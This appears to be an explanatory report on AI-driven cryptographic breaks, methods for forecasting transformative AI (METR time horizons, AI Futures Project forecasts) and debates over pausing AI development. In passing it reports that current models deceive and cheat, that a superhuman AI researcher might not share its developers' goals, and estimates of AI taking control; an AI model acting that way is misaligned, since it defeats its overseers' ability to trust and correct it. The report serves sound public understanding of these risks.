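RSA's strength is easy to track because there is a public list of challenge numbers to factor. The record had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) records that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number sixteen days later. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), both used AI agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

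These were ordinary computers running a known method faster. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys. The standard formula gives about 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for the 2,048-bit keys in common use. Each extra bit of security doubles the work, so 2,048-bit keys are still tens of billions of times harder to break than Lu's number. A 1,024-bit key is only about thirty times harder to break than Weis's, and Weis said many organisations with large stocks of graphics chips could now break one. NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, but some old equipment still uses them.

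The attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, used a new mathematical idea. HAWK's design team included researchers at Leiden University, and experts had examined the scheme for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it reduces the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which would take under four hours on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to break, but doubling the keys to restore their strength would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

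No one had deployed HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. Human cryptographers have also broken candidates late in the selection process, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on a laptop. But a model and a non-specialist can now do such work cheaply, and there are many other methods they could try next.

### Planning without a quantum date

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found the attack impractical at present, because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM. The group expects improvements to the attack but recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far less effort.

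Two days later, three American security agencies announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred or heard. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's accompanying advice that the discovery might be a way to attack common elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which does not necessarily mean that anyone can read messages. Neither account had official confirmation by 4 December.

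If they are right, z in Mosca's inequality has to be the earliest date on which anyone can break the encryption by any method, not only with a quantum computer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a quantum computer by 2035 and, independently, a 10 percent chance of a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers. The chance that the old encryption survives is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, so the risk rises from 30 to 37 percent. The second kind of attack would also come with less warning, because its discoverer can keep a mathematical result secret, whereas a quantum computer is a large machine with visible predecessors.

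The replacements could fail too, so being able to change methods again is more valuable than choosing the perfect one now. CIRG recommends systems that let engineers replace the encryption quickly, and hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics. An attacker has to break both parts of a hybrid, but if one part is RSA, only the other will still give any protection after a quantum computer arrives. Vought allows hybrids but warns that they are complicated and take a lot of resources.

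Hurrying has its own dangers. Ryan advises people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake made while rushing to change keys is more likely to expose their data than Anthropic's attack. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing. Secrecy about the attack adds to the danger, because a hospital or a small bank cannot judge which of its systems to change first. Withholding the details for a while is still reasonable, because publishing an attack on encryption also helps thieves and spies. A list of unready systems published in 1999 mostly helped the people repairing them. On 3 December NIST told organisations to speed up aggressively and said it would soon publish earlier dates for retiring the old methods.

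## How the time left before transformative AI is estimated

Engineers replacing encryption at least agree that their deadline is the first machine or method that can read their messages. People preparing for transformative AI disagree about the event as well as its date, so two forecasts of "2030" may refer to different events. The forecast dates have also changed quickly. In January 2026, two leading members of the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, expected AI to take over programming at the top AI companies, one in about 2029 and the other in about 2032. By November, both expected it to take over the companies' research as well, probably in 2027.

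### Which date matters

Most forecasts estimate when an AI system in some laboratory will be able to do a certain kind of work. The effects come later, because firms have to buy the system, test it and reorganise around it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the idea that AI could speed up its own development, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

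The time to prepare runs out when human decisions can no longer change the course of events, which may be earlier or later than either of those dates. A retraining programme can still help after AI is able to do a job, as long as employers adopt AI slowly. A rule about how companies may use AI to design its successors has to be in force before they do it, possibly before the public has noticed any effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share their goals, and that letting one improve AI anyway would leave people in an extremely bad position. If they are right, that rule has to be in force by about the time the first such system starts work, while retraining could remain useful for years.

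Many people in the field believe that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will soon transform the world. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats these as three separate claims. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together only about a 34 percent chance.

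### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask experts. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When researchers were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. The answers also changed quickly, since a similar survey a year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060. Researchers know what their own systems can do, but few have practice assigning probabilities to distant events.

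Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone enter a probability, revise it as news comes in and receive a score once the answer is known. Scoring encourages care on questions about next year, but much less on a question that may stay open until 2040. The platform also has to define the event precisely enough to settle disputes about whether it has happened, which can produce odd results. One long-running Metaculus question about general AI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay the date when the question resolves, even if AI had already taken over AI research.

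The short-term record of such forecasts is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, cite a 2025 survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, to reach 88 percent by the end of the year. It reached 81 percent. The respondents also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by about half. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, no simple correction would have fixed both.

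### The length of tasks AI can do

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced a more concrete measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task several times and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks take humans longer. The system's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

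The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the faster trend, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's update of 20 November 2026 found no slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models could by then do tasks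 that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was 3.6 months.

To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a target length and calculates:

months to target = log₂(target ÷ current length) × doubling time

A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a working week of about 40 hours. A model therefore needs log₂(50), or about 5.64, more doublings to get from a week to a year. That takes 22.6 months if each doubling takes four months, and 39.5 months if each takes seven. The table gives the formula's results for this and two other targets, starting from 20 November 2026.

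| Target | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | November 2029 | February 2032 |

The estimate depends as much on the target task length as on the doubling time, and nobody knows which target is right. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the task length he thought necessary for automating programming from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That change alone shortens the estimate by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

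An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the estimated dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the dates by about five months at the faster rate.

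Long tasks are harder to measure because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is slow and expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. Soon afterwards it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks but still described the models' abilities as increasingly difficult to measure.

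Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made early progress look faster than it was. But GPT-5 was already past this easier range in August 2025, and time horizons have grown faster since then.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. METR's November update included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who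 considered none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the METR-based task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so correcting for it would move the October 2028 date in the table to the middle of 2030. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but AI research is the kind of untidy work these forecasts are about.

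### How much AI speeds up researchers

Some forecasters prefer to measure how much faster AI makes the people who build it. The estimates for 2026 differ enormously:

- Engineers at Anthropic each contributed eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- Anthropic staff who answered a survey in April put their own speed-up at about four times on average.
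- An experiment that METR published in February found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the survey figure, if taken literally, would mean the company could do just as well without AI if its staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Its author considered a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

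*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. It assumes that the part AI adds, which is the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the added part doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would amount to full automation. The added part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and put full automation in May 2028.

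The date depends heavily on the starting measurement. METR's 1.2 gives May 2029, while the staff's own estimate of 4 gives September 2027.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The calculations so far assume a steady trend. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, each doubling could take less time than the last. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take 26 months instead of 40, and any number of doublings would take less than 40 months. In practice, some resource would run out first. But a change in the trend that is almost too small to measure can move a distant milestone by years, which is why forecasters who agree about the present can disagree so much about 2030.

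Two things work against this feedback. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and good ideas become harder to find as they use up the easy ones. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, shows how much these matter by working backwards from a doubled pace of progress in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. If each contributes half of normal progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.
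2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of the work done. Two to three times the progress therefore requires four to nine times the work.
3. The easy ideas have meanwhile been disappearing faster, so the work needed today is greater still.
4. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast.

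Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to this, though self-reports have the problems already described. The square root in the second step is an assumption. If researchers' work mattered more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take about five times the work instead of nine. For the same reason, a large gain in productivity may produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. With an exponent of 0.5, making researchers four times as fast would double the pace of software improvement, but would raise overall progress by only 50% if software normally contributes half of it.

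### One team's forecasts, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Eli Lifland and others. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence by the end of the year. The writers considered this fast course plausible, but their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario also included numerical predictions that anyone could check.

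In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, whereas the scenario had predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Progress on time horizons was at 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central run of the underlying model, progress was at 104 percent of the predicted pace.

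At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expected slightly later dates because it thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75 percent.

The next milestone in the team's forecasts is an "automated coder", reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates for this milestone earlier, mainly because new models had continued the faster trend in time horizons. In August the team also estimated the dates from the programming speed-up and from company revenue, and got similar results.

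| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks, since a superhuman AI researcher has to choose good experiments as well as write code. The August medians came with wide ranges. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

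### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision came mostly from one study. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews with its employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

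METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is a score that combines many tests. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop it. They add that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

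Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for the 80 percent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Even the public score depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. The study also covers only well-specified tasks, so it has the same weakness as the time horizons.

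The finding surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He adds that the acceleration is hard to see in public models, apart from one jump in the spring, and becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

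Lifland and colleagues took the study to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7). Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of that by November was less than 4 percent. Extending the recent pace in a straight line put the superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up put it in mid-2028. Their full model with feedback gave the earliest date, a median of February 2027, when they kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7. They all concluded that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

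These methods are less independent than they appear, because most rely on data from Anthropic and several start from METR's result. If the true acceleration were 1.3, at the bottom of METR's plausible range, attributing the same 80 percent to AI would give a speed-up of only 1.24, and the dates would move later again. The team published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not determine why its earlier model was wrong. Its return to 2027 is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it only weakly supports the original scenario, which predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

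### Those who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo traced most of their disagreement to whether better AI could use a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data so much more efficiently that a decade of progress took six months. For that to happen, AI progress would have to keep speeding up further progress through many tenfold improvements before the effect faded. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

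METR's study is good evidence that the feedback has started, but it does not resolve Erdil's doubt about how far the feedback will go. Seeing no bottlenecks at twice the normal speed is only weak evidence that none would appear at ten times the normal speed, since a shortage of computing power for experiments might appear only when researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

The two men also disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests, because 2027 is for automating AI research and 2040 is for automating everything. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Both men agreed that a difference between 20 and 50 percent on this same event is not huge, and that a serious plan is needed at either probability.

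Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to compare. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Planning around a moving date

Consider a government programme that takes three years and that officials started in January 2026. It will finish in January 2029. By Kokotajlo's median at the time it had almost a year to spare, and by his August median it was going to be 14 months late. Nothing about the programme had changed. (This treats the automated coder as the end of the window, which will be too early for some preparations.)

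Officials can use a forecast's whole range of dates to estimate the chance that a programme will finish in time. A three-year programme that started in August 2026 would finish in August 2029. Its chance of being in time would be slightly better than even under Lifland's August forecast and less than even under Kokotajlo's. If officials could do the same work in one year, the chance would rise to nearly nine in ten under Lifland's forecast and more than half under Kokotajlo's. Officials have some control over how long their programme takes, but little hope of settling the disagreement between forecasters.

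The direction of past revisions is not a reliable guide to the next one, because a forecaster who could reliably predict that direction would already have made the revision. Many revisions in 2026 were toward faster progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the November figure was about a working week. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved within three months from expecting superintelligence in most of a decade to expecting it by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). But during 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later.

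Officials can also agree in advance to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, much as Friedman wanted taxes to respond automatically to a slump. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold, which the company meets when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A threshold saves no time if people take months to agree that it has been crossed. Governments that wanted to rely on one would need regular access to companies' internal data, whereas METR had access for eleven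 weeks, by invitation.

### Forecasts that start a race

A forecast of AI can change the date it predicts, because the people building AI read it. If a company thinks a rival will automate AI research in a year, six months of extra safety testing would use up half the time left, compared with a twentieth if it expects ten years. When several companies believe the short forecast, each has a reason to hurry, and their hurrying helps make the forecast true. Similarly, chip makers came to use Moore's law, a 1965 forecast of how many components would fit on a computer chip, as a shared timetable for their research.

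The race can begin even if the forecast is wrong, as it did when fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to build its own. Anthropic evidently worries about helping its rivals, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR published the conclusion that progress had doubled, and rivals could learn from that alone that automating research works. Franck's committee raised the same concern about the bomb in 1945.

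It is unclear how much the forecasts make AI companies hurry, because the companies have plenty of other reasons to do so. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. That growth would attract competitors whatever anyone predicted about superintelligence. Keeping forecasts secret would do little to slow the companies, because they have better data than the public, and it would give governments less warning.

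A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. The November update calls for companies to pause or slow down, but its dates are based on the assumption that they won't. If companies did either, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher, and many people would conclude that the forecasters had been wrong, as many did about the year 2000 problem. Readers who believe the same date may hurry or hold back, depending largely on whether they expect their rivals to hold back.

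## The dispute over whether there is time to prepare for AI

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether there is time to prepare for AI. Some would start planning now for very fast change, and others would delay the change until the plans are ready. A third group expects most of society to adopt AI slowly and adjust as it goes.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that the inventions, discoveries and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev.

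If people had also thought and talked ten times as fast, only the dates of events would have changed. But technology can speed up while people don't. In a second version of the thought experiment, the century brings its usual amount of new technology, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also keep fixed schedules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, that month would bring as much change as ten months do now.

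MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause an acceleration of this size. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year.
2. The total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast, which is roughly a 25-fold increase every year. Companies train larger models, find more efficient algorithms and buy more computers to run them on.
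3. While AI does only a small share of research, this growth has little effect on the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at nearly AI's rate.
4. A great deal more research produces much faster technological progress.

The conclusion holds even if AI's growth slows from 25-fold to fivefold a year. Suppose AI and human researchers each do one unit of work, and AI's contribution then grows fivefold a year while the human contribution stays the same. Three years later the total is 126 units. Even if progress rises only with the square root of effort, it is then about 11 times as fast as with human researchers alone, enough for a century of progress in a decade.

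The step from more research to faster progress is the weakest in the argument. Drug trials take years no matter how many researchers there are, and particle physicists need expensive machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. The objection weakens their figure of a century more than their case for preparing, because a government would have plenty to deal with even if only software and the design of new microbes sped up tenfold.

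### What people can't leave to AI advisers

If AI becomes that capable, people could try leaving the hard problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will work for some problems but not others. New weapons may arrive before people have an AI adviser they have reason to trust. Reforming a slow institution takes years, however good the advice is. Early rules also set precedents, for example on who may claim resources in space or whether digital minds have rights.

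Some opportunities disappear as people learn more. While nobody knows which country or company will control the most powerful AI, each has a reason to agree to share power, in case it loses. Once the winner is known, it has much less reason to agree. People also have to decide who will get access to the best AI advice before they can rely on that advice.

In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden listed governance tasks that researchers could begin before any of this happened:

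- A norm against a "first strike", under which no country or company may start an intelligence explosion unless another already has or most nations agree.
- A worldwide speed limit on growth and innovation, perhaps five times the pace of 2023.
- A constitutional convention to decide how to handle the rest of the transition. It might have 1,000 members, drawn from nations in proportion to population, and a first round lasting a year.
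- Safeguards against a small group using obedient AI systems to seize power, such as limits on who can retrain them.
- Early promises not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, even if nobody can fully enforce them.

The speed limit would have to come before the convention. If technology moved 30 times as fast as today, a century's worth of progress would take just over three years, and the convention's first round would take one of them. The speed limit would spread that progress over 20 years. The convention would give India and China more than 170 seats each and the United States about 40, which the American government would be unlikely to accept while its companies lead in AI. Finnveden presents the list as research projects, not finished policies, and it is probably most useful for letting people criticize specific proposals before they have to decide quickly.

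### Proposals to slow down or stop

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", but want the world to be able to slow down if it needs to. Some news reports called the statement a demand for a slowdown.

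Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compares a slowdown then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so he argues that researchers could use an extra year or two to find out why and greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary slowdowns a few days earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026).

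Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model may help to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day period itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time this would gain:

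| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures assume the rule covers even small improvements to an AI model, so a weaker rule would gain less time. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the gain. Two months is very little compared with the seven years American regulators take on average to issue a workplace safety standard.

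Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments would then negotiate a slowdown both could accept. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

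Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, favors an early pause for a different reason. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk of AI taking control in that time is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A company that finds its AI becoming dangerous can stop developing it, but stopping does little good if a rival has already stolen a copy. The pause would therefore preserve the ability to slow down later, when the danger might be plainer. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up Christiano's view as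 a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

Campaigners for a ban want developers to stop by default. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. One draft treaty along these lines, which Lifland mentions as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's own plan, could postpone superintelligence for decades.

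### Verification and rivalry

For a long pause to work, governments that distrust each other have to check that nobody is cheating. Training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, because researchers can work them out in an ordinary office and test many of them on a small share of a company's computers.

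Suppose a country that broke an agreement would need twelve months to build a dangerous system, and inspectors would notice after three. Other governments would have nine months to respond. If better algorithms cut the twelve months to two, the country would finish before anyone noticed. A treaty that limits only chips can therefore weaken every year even if everyone obeys it, which is a good reason to limit research too. But inspectors would then have to watch what researchers do, and few governments or companies would welcome that. More thorough inspections would also reveal more to a rival, as with uranium mines in 1946.

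Without an agreement, a country can slow down only until its rival catches up, so a nine-month American lead allows the United States nine months of delay. Most of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland follows from this limit. The United States and its allies could perhaps gain a year or two for extra safety research, especially if they also slow China down, but they could not gain many years. Lifland therefore considers an agreement with China necessary, while Amodei considers it worth pursuing but hard to verify.

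Persuading China is harder when the leading AI company is the one calling for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion days before it suggested a pause in June. American critics have similar doubts. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, since Anthropic is currently winning. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) argues that safety campaigners still have to frighten both the sceptics and China. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will see a pause mainly as a trick or a chance to catch up.

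### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but he has recently examined the harm of waiting for it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing, which superintelligence might cure.

The simplest version of his argument takes a few lines. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Let p be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it increases average life expectancy if

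1,400 × (1 − p) > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. Bostrom doesn't consider a 97 percent risk acceptable, and his fuller models allow for safety research and for people valuing their later years less. They still often favour accepting a high risk. For many assumptions, they recommend moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

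This reasoning counts against some pauses much more than others. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so 80 percent of people now alive would survive to benefit. The table shows that share after different pauses.

| Pause | Risk afterwards | Share of people now alive who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% |
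| 2 years | 10% | 89% |
| 20 years | 10% | 77% |
| 20 years | 1% | 85% |

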